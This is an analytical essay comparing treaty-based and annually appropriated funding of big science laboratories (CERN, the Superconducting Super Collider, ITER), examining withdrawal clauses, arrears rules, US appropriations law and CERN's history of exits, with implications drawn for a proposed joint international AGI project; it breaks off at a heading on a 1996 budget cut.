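# Treaty commitments and annual budgets in big science, and what they imply for a joint AGI project

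## How states pay for large laboratories, and the argument drawn from it

States pay for their largest scientific laboratories in two main ways. For some laboratories, a national legislature approves the money each year. Others belong to an international organization set up by treaty, and each member state owes a share of its costs. Most of the examples come from three physics projects: CERN near Geneva, the Superconducting Super Collider in Texas and ITER in the south of France.

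The comparison now matters outside physics because of proposals for a joint AGI project. Several governments would own and oversee a programme to build artificial general intelligence, meaning AI able to do essentially all economically useful human work. The founders would have to decide how to keep members committed, and CERN's long life is an obvious argument for a treaty.

### Three laboratories

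CERN builds and runs particle accelerators, machines that collide particles so that physicists can study what comes out. It has operated since September 1954 under a treaty, the *Convention for the Establishment of a European Organization for Nuclear Research* (1953), and 25 member states now pay for it. Physicists using its Large Hadron Collider (LHC) discovered the Higgs boson in 2012.

The Superconducting Super Collider (SSC) was to be a collider like the LHC, but with a ring 87 km around, more than three times as long. The US government started the project in the 1980s, and Congress funded it year by year. The large foreign contributions that its backers hoped for never came, and Congress ended the project in October 1993, after spending about $2 billion (Riordan 2016, *A bridge too far*).

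ITER, which is still under construction, is an experimental reactor for nuclear fusion, the joining of light nuclei that powers the Sun. According to the Congressional Research Service's *ITER* (2025), the project's seven members (the European Union, China, India, Japan, Russia, South Korea and the United States) share the work under an agreement in force since October 2007, and full operation has been delayed to 2039. The United States helped design the reactor in the 1990s, suspended its part in October 1998 because Congress had not provided the money, and later rejoined.

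### Two ways of paying

In the United States, Congress normally acts twice before a project gets any money (Saturno 2023, *Authorizations and the Appropriations Process*). An authorization is a law that permits a programme to exist but supplies no money. An appropriation is the legislature's permission to spend a stated sum, usually for one budget year. Congress can authorize a programme and then appropriate less than the programme needs, or nothing, even if the authorizing law named a minimum sum. Under the rules of both chambers, a treaty can take the place of the authorizing law, but the project still needs an appropriation.

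An assessed contribution is the payment a member owes an international organization under an agreed scale. CERN's scale is based on national income. In CERN's published table for 2026, contributions total 1.23 billion Swiss francs. Germany owes 20.4% of that, the United Kingdom 15.1% and Estonia 0.17% (about two million francs).

CERN's Council also votes on its budget every year. Each member state has one vote, and the budget needs a two-thirds majority of the members present and voting. A government that is outvoted still owes its share, whereas a majority in Congress can stop spending by voting against it.

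A CERN member loses its vote in the Council once its arrears (contributions due but unpaid) exceed everything it owed for the current year and the year before. A waiver differs from arrears because the other members consent to it. The CERN Council (2026) released Ukraine, an associate member at war, from its whole contribution for 2026 and spread the shortfall over the member states.

ITER's members pay mainly in kind, supplying components, staff or services instead of cash. Fusion for Energy's *What is the European contribution to ITER?* explains that each party signs contracts with its own industry and research bodies, then delivers the finished parts. According to ITER's published figures, Europe bears 45.6% of the construction cost and the six other members 9.1% each, with nine-tenths of the total paid in kind. Europe pays the most because the facility stands on its territory. A European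 Commission working document states that each party promised its components whatever they finally cost to make. If a legislature votes less money one year, the party therefore still owes the same components but delivers them later.

The United States pays for its ITER parts out of annual appropriations, despite the treaty. Congress provided $200 million for fiscal 2025 and about $171 million for 2026. The Department of Energy requests $77.5 million for 2027 in its Office of Science's *Science FY 2027 Congressional Justification*. A project can therefore be both treaty-funded and annually funded, so the useful comparison is between yearly votes with and without a treaty behind them.

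Governments sometimes write this dependence into the promise itself, using an availability-of-funds clause that makes payment conditional on the legislature voting the money. The Council of the European Union's *Council Decision* (1998) reproduces the statement the United States made when it prolonged its part in the ITER design work in September 1998. The United States declared that its participation was "subject to the availability of appropriated funds" and was not a commitment to build anything, and a month later the funds were not available.

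### The argument in five steps

The case for a treaty runs as follows.

1. A large laboratory takes longer to build and use than any government stays in office.
2. A legislature that votes the money every year reopens the decision every year, and one lost vote can end the project.
3. A treaty raises the cost of leaving. It creates a binding commitment, which is an obligation under international law whether or not any court can enforce it, and it usually contains a withdrawal clause, the provision on when and how a member may leave and what it still owes.
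4. Projects that states fund under a treaty therefore last longer than projects that depend on a yearly vote alone.
5. A joint AGI project should therefore rest on a treaty, if its founders want it to last.

Step 1 is well supported. The United States had worked with its partners on ITER for eleven years by 1998, according to the American Institute of Physics (1998), and the Department of Energy now expects to make cash payments to the project until 2040. The SSC was much shorter-lived but still spanned three presidencies.

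Step 2 relies on the way yearly risks compound. If a project has a chance *p* of being cancelled at each yearly vote, its chance of surviving *n* votes is (1 − *p*)^*n*. At 5% a year, that is 60% after ten votes and 36% after twenty. Real risks are not constant. The House of Representatives backed construction of the SSC by 331 votes to 92 in 1989, and the risk of cancellation grew afterwards with the project's costs and the pressure on the federal budget. But the formula shows why a modest yearly risk worries anyone planning a thirty-year machine. Riordan comes close to making the same point from history. He writes that the LHC never faced the yearly battles in Congress and threats of termination that the SSC did, and that when a large cost overrun appeared in 2001, the member states dealt with it in CERN's Council.

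The strength of step 3 depends on the treaty. A CERN member may leave by written notice, subject to any minimum period that the Council has set for a programme, and the departure takes effect at the end of the following financial year. Leaving therefore takes between one and two years from the date of notice, which is a weak deterrent. If CERN's members are in a state of lock-in, where they would lose more by leaving than by staying, much of that loss must come from outside the withdrawal clause, such as their physicists' access or the machines that they have already paid for.

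The division of work at ITER may bind the partners together more tightly than the law does. Euronews' *Europe has cut ties with Russia* (2026) reports that Russia still has a role in the project despite EU sanctions. According to Antena 3's *Cum a ajuns Rusia să colaboreze la cel mai mare reactor termonuclear*, ITER's director-general, Pietro Barabaschi, told *The Economist* that no member's supplies are indispensable but that finding replacements can cause delays.

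Step 4 treats a project's survival and its members' staying as the same outcome, but a project can survive a member's departure. When the United States dropped out of ITER in 1998, the European Union, Japan and Russia confirmed that they would continue for three years at the level of resources they had planned (Fusion Program Notes, *ITER Plans to Move Forward*, 1998). The SSC had in effect one payer, so one legislature could end it. Some of the durability that people credit to treaties may come from having several payers.

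Step 5 also moves from CERN to AGI without enough support. The CERN Convention rules out work for military requirements and obliges the organization to make its results generally available, so a member that left to work alone would gain little that it could not already read. It is far from clear that the same is true of AGI.

### The rival reading

A sceptic could accept most of these facts and still argue that a treaty only delays a state that wants to leave, since the state can give notice, wait out the notice period and go. On this view, CERN has lasted because its members continued to want it.

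The two readings differ on whether a treaty only delays a state's departure or makes the state less likely to decide to leave. In an invented example, a state without a treaty has a 5% chance each year of deciding to leave, so by the formula above, its chance of still being a member after twenty years is 36%. A treaty that only adds two years' notice raises this to 40%, because only a decision made in the first eighteen years would take effect by then. A treaty that instead deters leaving enough to cut the yearly chance to 1% raises it to 82%. Long membership by contented states cannot settle the dispute, since both readings predict it. Better evidence comes from states that had a strong reason to leave and had time to do it.

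Delay has some value even so. Two years' warning lets the remaining members find money, reassign components or talk the leaver round.

### Three forms of defection

Defection here means formally leaving a joint project, underpaying, or running a rival programme while still a member.

Formal exit is the easiest kind to see because it usually leaves a dated document, but the American departure from ITER was less clear-cut. The six-year design agreement expired on 21 July 1998, and the Department of Energy, under pressure from Congress, did not sign the extension in time, according to Fusion Program Notes' *ITER Extension Agreement* (1998). A one-year extension followed in September, and then the suspension of American participation. The United States had never promised to build the reactor, so leaving did not break a commitment to build it.

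A state can underpay without giving notice or making a public statement. In December 2007, two months after the current ITER agreement entered into force, Congress cut a planned $160 million for the project. That year's budget came to $37 million in 2023 dollars, according to a Congressional Research Service table, and the United States remained a member in full standing.

A rival programme is the hardest form of defection to identify. CORDIS's *US to pin its nuclear fusion hopes on ITER* reports that about fifty American researchers worked on a national fusion experiment called FIRE after 1998. The United States was outside ITER for most of that time, so FIRE was more a substitute for ITER than a defection from within. The US budget request for 2027 is a closer fit. It would cut the money for ITER by more than half while raising other fusion research from $635 million to $678 million. It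 also includes $10 million for a new Office of Fusion to build up an "American-driven fusion energy industry", a phrase quoted in the American Nuclear Society's *Proposed FY 2027 DOE, NRC budgets ask for less*. But this may be only an ordinary national programme, since a member of ITER may do fusion research at home. The CERN Convention likewise doesn't forbid a member to build its own accelerator. A treaty can therefore prevent formal exit entirely and still do nothing about the other two forms of defection.

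Legal texts show what a state owes and the formal consequences of leaving, but not whether the state pays. Budget tables show any underpayment. Histories give the order of events and the reasons politicians offered, which may not have been their real reasons.

The American record in ITER allows a before-and-after comparison, because the United States took part in the same broad project first without a treaty to build the reactor and then with one. Much else stayed constant, though the design, the price and the government in Washington all changed in between. Theory can explain why a state might keep a promise that no court will enforce, but estimating how often states do so requires statistics on many treaties, few of which concern laboratories.

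### Why three famous cases cannot settle the question

CERN, the SSC and ITER are famous because of how they turned out. CERN lasted, for example, and the SSC was cancelled. Anyone who picks cases by their outcomes and then looks for a cause will find one that seems to fit, even if it did not produce the outcome.

If ten of twenty treaty laboratories survived, and ten of twenty funded by yearly votes, legal form would have made no difference to survival. A writer could still make a persuasive case for treaties by comparing one celebrated survivor from the first group with one celebrated failure from the second. Testing that case requires looking also at treaty projects that failed and annually funded ones that lasted. Fermilab, the US accelerator laboratory near Chicago, has run for decades on annual appropriations. The space station, which cost far more than the SSC and faced the same yearly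 fights in Congress, was built and is in orbit.

The SSC and the LHC differed in more than how they were funded. Riordan counts at least a dozen good reasons that people have suggested for the SSC's cancellation, chiefly continuing cost overruns, the lack of significant foreign contributions and the end of the Cold War. CERN built the LHC in an existing tunnel with an experienced staff, whereas the SSC's managers had to assemble a laboratory from nothing on a new site, which Riordan and his co-authors estimate added about $2 billion to the cost. Riordan concludes that the SSC was too large and expensive for any single nation to pursue mainly by itself, and he thinks a more modest collider at Fermilab would probably have survived, even with annual appropriations. If he is right, annual votes endangered the SSC mainly because so much else had already gone wrong.

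## What the legal texts bind states to do

The CERN and ITER treaties bind their members in nearly opposite ways. A state can leave CERN cheaply, but while it is a member, the others can outvote it on how much it owes, and any one of them can take it to an international court. A state that leaves ITER still owes its share of the reactor's construction cost, but no court can hear a claim for that money unless the state agrees.

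Under either treaty, a government has to get the money from its own legislature. This is harder for the United States than for most of CERN's members.

### How CERN sets a member's bill

Each member state pays a percentage share of CERN's total contributions for the year. Under Article VII of the CERN Convention, the share depends on net national income, which is roughly what a country earns in a year minus wear and tear on its buildings and machines. The Council must set the scale of shares every three years, by a two-thirds majority of all the member states, using average income over the latest three years for which statistics are available. It now sets the scale every year. Germany's share was 21.13% for 2024 and 20.44% for 2026.

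CERN's *2011 Budget* (2010) contains a worked example. For each country, CERN combined three years of income as follows:

income used = −7/6 × (2007) + 2/6 × (2008) + 11/6 × (2009)

CERN's formula, which it calls a weighted average because the three weights add up to one, is equivalent to fitting a straight line through the three years and extending it to 2011, the year of the payment. Finland's income averaged €129.1 billion over the period but fell in 2009, and the formula put it at €114.7 billion, lower than in any of the three years. A country in recession therefore gets relief quickly, and the other members pay a little more because the shares must still add up to 100%. That removes one reason for a government in trouble to default or leave.

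The treaty does not set the total budget, which the Council votes on each year. Each state has one vote, and a budget needs a two-thirds majority, or 17 votes if all 25 members take part. On the 2026 scale, the 17 smallest contributors together pay 23% of the total, so in principle they could adopt a budget without the support of the eight largest, which would have to pay the other 77%. The nine smallest, which together pay about 6%, could block a budget.

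CERN is unlikely to work like that, and its procedures give the biggest contributors some protection. Every member state sits on the Finance Committee, which examines financial proposals before the Council does. To recommend the 2011 scale, the committee needed two-thirds of the member states and at least 51% of the contributions. Germany, France and the United Kingdom together paid 49.9% that year, so the three could block the recommendation.

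Under the original 1953 text of the CERN Convention, a reluctant state was easier to outvote because a simple majority could adopt a budget, but no state had to pay more than 25% of the cost of the basic programme. The amended version, in force since January 1971, requires a two-thirds majority to adopt a budget and leaves any cap on a member's share to the Council.

The total can also fall. In 2010, the Council cut members' contributions by 135 million Swiss francs over five years, according to *CERN Approves Revised Plan* (2010). CERN therefore has no guaranteed income under its treaty. Its members have promised to pay their shares of whatever total the Council votes.

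### Joining a programme for a minimum period

CERN divides its work into programmes, and a member pays only for those it joins, though it must join at least one that the Convention classes as basic. When the Council approved a large new accelerator in February 1971, ten of the twelve members joined the programme (Adams 1971, *The European 300 GeV Programme*). The other two could stay in CERN without paying for the accelerator.

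Article III, paragraph 4, contains the strongest protection against early departures. The Council may, by a two-thirds majority of all the member states, set a minimum initial period of participation in a programme, together with a limit on spending during that period. After that, it can change either one only if no participating member votes against the change. Each participant gives up its right to leave for a fixed number of years in exchange for a known limit on the programme's spending.

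The arrangement suits a project like the 1971 accelerator, which Adams expected to take eight years. But the Council doesn't have to set a minimum period, and if it doesn't, only the ordinary notice rule applies.

### What CERN can do about a member that doesn't pay

The first penalty for arrears is the loss of the member's vote in the Council, which comes slowly because of the two-year threshold. If a state owes the same amount each year and pays only a fraction *f* of it, its arrears after *n* years equal *n*(1 − *f*) annual contributions. The state loses its vote once its arrears exceed two annual contributions.

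- A state that pays nothing loses its vote in the third year.
- A state that pays half loses it in the fifth year.
- A state that pays 90% loses it in the twenty-first year.

The rule therefore applies fairly soon to a state that refuses to pay anything, but a state could underpay slightly for two decades before the rule applied. Even then, the Council may decide by a two-thirds majority to let the state keep its vote, if it accepts that the state failed to pay in full for reasons outside its control.

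Under Article XIII, the Council can also expel a member that fails to meet its obligations, by a two-thirds vote of all member states. Expulsion is a serious threat to a government whose physicists want to keep working at CERN, but not to one that wants to leave. That government might even get out sooner by provoking expulsion than by giving notice.

Under Article XI, any dispute between members about the Convention goes to the International Court of Justice if the Council can't settle it, unless the states involved agree on another method. The Court is the United Nations court for disputes between states, and a member can't avoid a case by refusing to take part.

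Only states can bring such cases, so CERN could not sue for the money it is owed. Another member government would have to decide that the debt was worth a public dispute. If it won and the debtor still refused to pay, its remaining legal step would be to ask the UN Security Council to act. Two CERN members, France and the United Kingdom, hold vetoes there.

### Leaving CERN

Article XII barred any withdrawal for the first seven years, which ended in September 1961. Since then, a member has been free to leave once any minimum period for a programme is over. Membership ends at the close of the financial year after the one in which the state gives notice. CERN's financial year runs from January to December, so the notice period ranges from 12 months for a state that gives notice on 31 December to 24 months for one that does so on 1 January.

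The notice period used to be shorter. Under the 1953 text, it ranged from three to fifteen months, and a state that gave notice by the end of September had left by the end of December.

A state that leaves CERN also gives up its share of any money left over if the organization dissolves, however long it contributed. Article XIV divides that surplus among the states that are members at the time of dissolution, in proportion to what they have paid. It also makes those members cover any deficit, so a state that expected CERN to end in debt would have a reason to leave before it dissolved.

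Rejoining CERN could be expensive. The Convention has no special route for former members, so a state that left would presumably have to apply like any newcomer. New members need the unanimous consent of the existing ones. They also owe a special contribution towards equipment that CERN has already bought, and the Council decides how much.

### The ITER Agreement

The seven ITER members signed the *Agreement on the Establishment of the ITER International Fusion Energy Organization* (2006) in Paris on 21 November 2006, and it entered into force on 24 October 2007. Under Article 8, their required contributions are set out in two separate documents, one giving the estimated value of each phase and the other the division of the cost. The ITER Council, where all the members sit, can update the contributions only unanimously.

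An individual member has more protection in ITER's budget votes than in CERN's. The ITER Council must agree unanimously on the total budget for each phase. For the annual budget, members seek consensus and, if they fail, hold a vote weighted by their contributions. A member can therefore be outvoted on a year's spending, but it can veto an increase in the total beyond the range already allowed. The veto does not protect it from the rising cost of the components it has promised to make.

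The ITER Agreement has much weaker provisions on non-payment than the CERN Convention. None of its 29 articles removes the vote of a member that fails to pay or allows the other members to expel that member. Under Article 25, the parties to a dispute must consult each other, and either side can then ask for mediation, normally by the chair of the Council. The mediator recommends a solution. If that fails, the parties may agree on arbitration or some other method, but either side can refuse. The Agreement has no equivalent of the CERN Convention's route to the International Court.

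Article 26 makes up for some of this. No member could announce its withdrawal during the first ten years, which ended in October 2017. Since then, any member except the host may withdraw, and its membership ends at the close of the following financial year, as at CERN. The host is Euratom, the European Union's nuclear energy body. A withdrawing member still owes its full contribution to the construction cost. If it leaves while the reactor is operating, it also owes its share of the cost of decommissioning the plant.

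It makes sense to bar the host from leaving, because the other members can replace a missing component but can't easily move a half-built reactor. The ban also gives them some assurance that Europe, the host, won't take their components and then close the project.

#### The 2036 deadline

Article 24 gives members another way to leave, which may matter more than the withdrawal clause. The Agreement lasts for 35 years, until October 2042, and normally reserves the last five for shutting the reactor down. Shutdown would therefore begin in October 2037, but ITER now expects full operation only in 2039.

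So the members will need to extend the Agreement, or at least shorten the shutdown period, to use the machine properly. The Council may extend it by up to ten years in total, but only by a unanimous decision made at least six years before the Agreement expires, which means by October 2036.

A refusal would not break the treaty or require notice of withdrawal. The member would still owe its construction share but could avoid years of operating costs. Its refusal could also deny the other members most of the experiments they had paid for. A government in this position could demand a good deal in return for its vote. Amending the Agreement would not solve the problem, since every party must ratify an amendment.

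#### Rival programmes

Neither treaty stops a member from running a competing programme. Article II of the CERN Convention requires CERN's laboratories to avoid duplicating research in the member states, but places no matching duty on the states. Article 20 of the ITER Agreement limits technology that members receive through ITER to peaceful purposes, but confirms that they may use independently developed technology as they like.

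The duties to share information also have exceptions. A CERN member may withhold information if it considers that disclosure would harm its security. An ITER member need not transfer equipment or technology if doing so would breach its own export controls. These exceptions have probably made little difference in particle physics, where almost everything is public.

### The two treaties compared

| | CERN Convention | ITER Agreement |
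|---|---|---|
| Member's share | Follows national income (Article VII) | Fixed by agreement, mostly in kind (Article 8) |
| Total cost | Two-thirds of members voting, each year (Article V) | Unanimous vote on the total budget; consensus or weighted vote on the annual one (Article 6) |
| Duration | No end date | 35 years, with up to 10 more by unanimous vote (Article 24) |
| Earliest withdrawal notice | After seven years, or later if a programme has a minimum period (Articles III and XII) | After ten years; never for the host (Article 26) |
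| Notice period | 12 to 24 months | 12 to 24 months, if the financial year is the calendar year |
| Debt after leaving | No exit fee | Full construction share, plus a decommissioning share if the reactor is operating |
| Penalty for arrears | Loss of vote; possible expulsion (Articles V and XIII) | None in the Agreement |
| Unsettled disputes | International Court of Justice (Article XI) | Arbitration only if both sides agree (Article 25) |

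### What leaving costs a member that pays 100 a year

Take a member that owes 100 a year and would pay 1,000 if it stayed for another ten years. (The figures ignore inflation and interest.)

At CERN, a member that gives notice on 31 December owes one more annual contribution, or 100. If it gives notice a day later, on 1 January, it owes two contributions, or 200. Either way, it saves at least 800 over the ten years. If a minimum period still has six years to run, the member owes at least 600.

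At ITER, the cost of leaving depends on how much of the reactor remains to be built. If the member's construction share still has ten years to run, leaving costs 1,000, the same as staying, and the member loses its vote and its access to the results. If construction has finished, the member owes 100 or 200 for the notice period, plus its share of the decommissioning cost.

| Situation when the member gives notice | Owed after notice | Saved over ten years |
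|---|---|---|
| CERN, on 31 December | 100 | 900 |
| CERN, on 1 January | 200 | 800 |
| CERN, six years of a minimum period left | At least 600 | At most 400 |
| ITER, ten years of construction payments left | 1,000 | 0 |
| ITER, two years of construction payments left | 200 | 800 |
| ITER, reactor operating | 100 to 200, plus decommissioning share | 800 to 900, less decommissioning share |

In the early years of construction, ITER's written terms are therefore much tougher than CERN's, but they weaken as construction nears its end. A member that withdraws from ITER with two years of payments left owes no more than a state that gives CERN notice of withdrawal in January.

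However, the 1,000 is a debt, and the member may never pay it. If the member puts the probability of eventually having to pay at *q*, its expected cost of leaving is 1,000*q*. At *q* = 0.2, this is 200, the same as the notice payments of a CERN member that leaves in January and pays in full. So the ITER clause deters a departure more strongly than CERN's notice rule only if the member puts *q* above 0.2. I would not assume that it does, because there is no compulsory court.

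The size of the debt is also open to argument, because members promised components as well as cash, and a government that had left could dispute what its undelivered components would have cost. Article 26 says only that the ITER Organization will document the details "in consultation with the withdrawing Party".

### Why a treaty cannot spend money in the United States

In the United States, Congress must appropriate the money to pay even a clear and undisputed treaty debt. Under the Appropriations Clause of the Constitution, money may leave the Treasury only "in Consequence of Appropriations made by Law". An appropriation is an ordinary law that must pass both chambers. The president makes treaties with the consent of two-thirds of the Senate, and the House of Representatives has no vote on them. If a treaty could appropriate money, the president and the Senate could spend public money without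 the House.

The purchase of Alaska is an early example. In 1867, the United States promised to pay Russia $7.2 million within ten months of exchanging ratifications, and it took possession of the territory that October. The treaty created the debt, but the House, which had not voted on the treaty, didn't approve the money until July 1868, and Russia was paid more than three months late.

The Antideficiency Act applies the same principle to individual officials. A federal employee may not commit the government to a payment before Congress has appropriated the money, unless another law allows it. Anyone who knowingly breaks the rule risks a fine and up to two years in prison. An American negotiator with one year's budget therefore can't simply promise foreign partners ten years of payments.

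Most American international agreements are executive agreements, which the president concludes without the two-thirds Senate vote that the Constitution requires for treaties. Congress approves or authorizes some of them by ordinary law, and the president makes others under existing powers. International law treats all of these as binding. None of them supplies money either, although an agreement that both chambers have approved at least starts with the House's support.

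American negotiators often ask for an availability-of-funds clause, like the one in the International Space Station agreement, so that the United States isn't in breach if Congress votes too little money. Without the clause, the shortfall would be a breach, because under Article 27 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a state can't use its domestic law to excuse its failure to perform a treaty.

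The ITER Agreement has no such clause in its 29 articles. The European Commission's *Commission Decision of 17 November 2006 on Provisional Application of the Agreement* (2006) records that, in the months before the Agreement entered into force, the signatories would follow its terms as far as their domestic laws allowed. That qualification ended once the Agreement was in force.

Even so, the United States isn't automatically in breach if Congress appropriates too little in one year. Article 8 describes contributions over the whole life of the Agreement, so a component delivered late may count only as a delay, whereas an unpaid cash contribution is easier to identify as a default. Leaving out the clause gives the other members a better legal argument, but it doesn't prevent Congress from underfunding the contribution.

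### Governments that control their own budget votes

In a parliamentary system, the government usually holds office because it has a majority in parliament, and the same majority passes the budget, so a government that signs a treaty can normally pay for it. In the British House of Commons, only the government can propose new spending. A defeat on the budget as a whole would traditionally bring the government down, so its own MPs have a strong reason not to strike out a payment to CERN.

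In 1970 Margaret Thatcher, then education and science secretary, announced in a written answer to Parliament that the United Kingdom would help build CERN's new accelerator (Hansard, 1970). She added that the government had found the money within the existing civil science budget. An American cabinet secretary could have announced the same intention, but Congress would still have had to approve the spending.

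Parliamentary control doesn't prevent a later government from reversing a decision. Adams recounts that Britain had refused to join an earlier version of the same accelerator. Between that refusal and Thatcher's answer, CERN had roughly halved the cost and Britain had elected a new government. A parliamentary system gives the same people the power to sign and the power to pay, but an election can transfer both powers to people who dislike the project. Minority governments and quarrelling coalitions also weaken the connection between signing and paying.

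This complicates any comparison between CERN and American projects, because none of CERN's 25 member states has an American-style presidential system. If its members pay more reliably than the United States does, the cause could be the treaty, their systems of government, or both, and CERN's record alone isn't enough to tell which.

### Promising money for several years

Some governments can also commit themselves beyond the current budget. Germany's federal budget can include commitment authorizations, which allow a ministry to sign contracts now for payments due in later years. Parliament still has to approve the money each year, but by then the government has legal obligations to its contractors, so refusing the money would save less and cause more trouble.

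The European Union's arrangements for ITER cover three periods, each shorter than the last. The Council of the European Union's *Council Decision of 27 March 2007 establishing the European Joint Undertaking* (2007) set up Fusion for Energy for 35 years to supply Europe's contribution. A 2013 amendment fixed Euratom's payment to Fusion for Energy for 2014 to 2020 at €2.915 billion, an average of about €416 million a year. The Union then adopted a separate budget each year.

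According to the decision's preamble, the seven-year figure "illustrates the will of the legislative authority" and doesn't affect the powers of those who adopt the budget. But officials could plan around it, and anyone who wanted to cut the payment had to argue against a published figure.

Congress has similar tools, and they could do part of a treaty's work without any foreign partner.

- A multi-year appropriation gives an agency more than one year to commit the money. A no-year appropriation has no deadline at all. Both let a project carry money forward, but neither promises any more of it.
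- An advance appropriation provides money now for a future budget year, so the project already has next year's funds when the next budget fight begins.
- Full funding means appropriating the whole cost of something before work starts. Congress normally buys warplanes this way, because half a warplane is no use to anyone.
- A multi-year contract can include a cancellation charge. The Defense Department uses such contracts for some weapons, and the charge works much like the exit cost in a treaty.

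Advance and full funding can carry a project through a deadlock in Congress that might otherwise stop it. With annual appropriations, a project needs a new vote to continue. Once Congress has provided the money in advance, opponents can take it back only by passing a new law through both chambers and either getting the president's signature or overriding a veto.

Congress can still cancel funding it has provided in advance, because one Congress can't stop a later one from repealing its laws. For decades, Congress had funded the Corporation for Public Broadcasting two years ahead, partly to shield it from political pressure. In July 2025, it cancelled about $1.1 billion that it had already provided for the next two budget years.

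If the US government cancels a contract, the contractor can sue for damages in the US Court of Federal Claims. A foreign government generally can't use that court to collect a treaty debt, because the law governing the court excludes claims arising from treaties.

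## CERN since 1954: who left, who threatened to leave, and who paid less

Two states have left CERN since 1954: Yugoslavia at the end of 1961 and Spain at the end of 1968. Spain rejoined in 1983. Serbia, once part of Yugoslavia, joined in 2019, according to CERN's *Member states*. Britain threatened to leave in the 1980s and Germany in 1996, but both stayed.

CERN's members have accumulated roughly 1,200 years of membership between them, with two exits, or one for every 600 years. Both exits came in the first fifteen years, which account for only about 180 of those membership years. At that rate, about eleven more members would have left since then, but none has. Two exits are too few to give a reliable rate, but leaving seems to have become less attractive after 1968.

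Members have tried to pay less far more often than they have left. Usually they did it through CERN's Council, by cutting everyone's bill.

### Yugoslavia and Spain

Yugoslavia left because it struggled to pay its contributions, according to CERN's *Yugoslavia quits*. It warned the Council informally on 19 May 1961 and gave formal notice on 29 September, just as the Convention's seven-year bar on withdrawal ended, so it seems to have left as soon as the treaty allowed. Formal notice in May would also have taken effect that December, so the bar could have delayed Yugoslavia's exit only if it had wanted to leave before the spring of 1961.

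Spain bargained over its contribution for longer. Aguilar-Benitez (2023), in *Fifty Years of the IMFP and HEP in Spain (1973-2023)*, puts Spain's 1962 contribution at about 3 million Swiss francs, or 4.2% of CERN's budget. The Council cut Spain's bill by 50% for 1964, 35% for 1965 and 20% for 1966. Spain then asked for a 35% reduction from 1967. The Finance Committee rejected the request, and the Council allowed 20%.

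In the summer of 1968, Spain asked CERN to halve its contribution for five years and said it would otherwise leave at the end of the year. Based on 1962 figures, the reduction would have been about 1.5 million francs a year, or 2% of CERN's budget. Spain and CERN never reached an agreement. CERN's *Spain quits* reproduces Council minutes showing that Spain gave notice of withdrawal in August, asked the Council to suspend the notice, and confirmed in June 1969 that it had left in December 1968.

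Spain said it could not afford its share of CERN's budget, which was growing to pay for a new accelerator, according to Physics Today's *Plans for Spain to rejoin CERN* (1982). Spain had also offered El Escorial, near Madrid, as the accelerator's site, but CERN had left it off the shortlist. Aguilar-Benitez, then training as a particle physicist in Madrid, describes the resulting upset as probably an alibi.

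Spain's departure mainly hurt Spanish physics. Three senior people left the national nuclear research centre, and some doctoral students stayed abroad. The few who remained in Madrid kept analysing photographs from CERN's detectors with help from a CERN group, so they still had access to the data after Spain left.

Spain's return was easier than the treaty's terms for new members suggest. Spain had left after failing to get its contribution halved. When it rejoined, the Council gave it a six-year transition during which it paid between 30% and 83% of the normal amount, starting at less than half.

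Spain has since underpaid twice while remaining a member. It fell behind in 1992 and 1993, then agreed in 1994 to a temporary reduction in its contributions, averaging 23%, which it would repay later. It fell behind again in 2011 and 2012, and in November 2012 CERN's director-general put the debt at 137 million francs. Spain's share was then about 8.8% of annual contributions of roughly a billion francs, so under the two-year rule it would have lost its vote only if it owed about 175 million. Spain could therefore probably still vote on the budget while a year and a half in arrears.

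### Britain, 1984 to 1988

Britain's quarrel with CERN started over a bill that was rising quickly from a low level. Hansard (1985) gives the figures below. The middle column excludes the effects of inflation and exchange-rate changes.

| Financial year | Paid to CERN (£ million) | At 1984–85 prices and exchange rates (£ million) | Share of UK science budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1972–73 | 9.4 | 53.4 | 6.7% |
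| 1976–77 | 23.2 | 43.0 | 10.2% |
| 1982–83 | 26.6 | 30.0 | 5.5% |
| 1984–85 | 35.5 | 35.5 | 6.5% |

Britain paid CERN a third less in real terms in 1984–85 than in 1972–73, but its cash bill had risen by 34% in two years. Herwig Schopper, CERN's director-general, told Physics Today (*British particle physicists reject proposed cuts for CERN*) that a new scale of members' shares had added about 15% and the pound's fall against the Swiss franc another 15%. Britain paid from the general budget of the Science and Engineering Research Council, which also funded most other physics and chemistry in British universities. Schopper proposed that Britain put the CERN payment in a separate budget, as many other members did.

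In March 1984, Britain's science funding bodies set up a review of particle physics under John Kendrew, a Nobel laureate in chemistry. Ministers disagreed about it from the start. Peter Rees, a Treasury minister, told Margaret Thatcher in *Proposed Review of High Energy Particle Physics* that the review was hardly worth doing if it could not consider radical options for CERN. Geoffrey Howe, the foreign secretary, worried in *Review of High Energy Particle Physics (HEPP)* that other governments would see the review as a step towards withdrawal and a sign of weak commitment to European collaboration.

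Kendrew's group, which reported in June 1985, assumed that Britain could not reasonably leave before CERN finished its next collider, LEP, at the end of 1989, citing the importance of international collaboration. Under the notice rule alone, Britain could have left two or three years earlier. The group recommended that Britain cut its spending on particle physics by at least a quarter by 1991. Ministers told Parliament that the group also recommended staying in CERN after 1989 only at a significantly lower cost (Hansard, 1985).

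Britain's share of CERN's budget followed its national income, so to pay a quarter less it needed either a special exemption or a 25% cut in the whole budget. Christopher Llewellyn Smith, an Oxford physicist who had advised the group, said that the recommendation amounted to cutting everyone's contribution by that much, and that CERN could not absorb this and remain world-class. Physics Today pointed out that CERN would lose less money if Britain left than from such a cut.

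Stevenson's *Funding Crisis Forces Britain Closer to Pulling Out of CERN* reports that members of the British government's advisory board on science told the education secretary, Kenneth Baker, that they would have to recommend withdrawal at some point unless Britain's bill fell substantially. Britain also persuaded the Council to commission an outside review of CERN's management, which the French physicist Anatole Abragam chaired.

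Abragam's panel didn't find the savings Britain wanted. Its interim findings strongly criticized CERN's management, accounting and personnel policies, but its most urgent proposal, to cut the staff of 3,500 by 500 within two years, would have cost money at first. Turney also reports, in *Report Critical of CERN Fails to Identify Savings*, that Kendrew's group had wanted Britain to spend no more than £30 million a year at CERN.

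In June 1988, the Council acted on parts of the final report. According to Physics Today, it offered early retirement, which 230 employees took, and planned to reduce the staff to 2,950 by the end of 1996. It also agreed on a new way of calculating dues from 1990, which would lower Britain's bill mainly at Italy's expense. Britain wanted the new method a year sooner, and Baker told Parliament that it would not announce a decision on membership until the Council had settled the date (Hansard). Britain did not get the earlier date, but on 15 December 1988 Baker announced that it would remain a member and listed matters that it still wanted CERN to pursue (Hansard 1988).

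Britain therefore got a better formula and a smaller CERN staff, but nothing close to a 25% cut. The commitment to see LEP through gave the other members more than four years to make an offer. That supports the view that delay has value, but it isn't clear how much of the delay came from the treaty and how much from Britain's willingness to wait.

### The German-led cut of 1996

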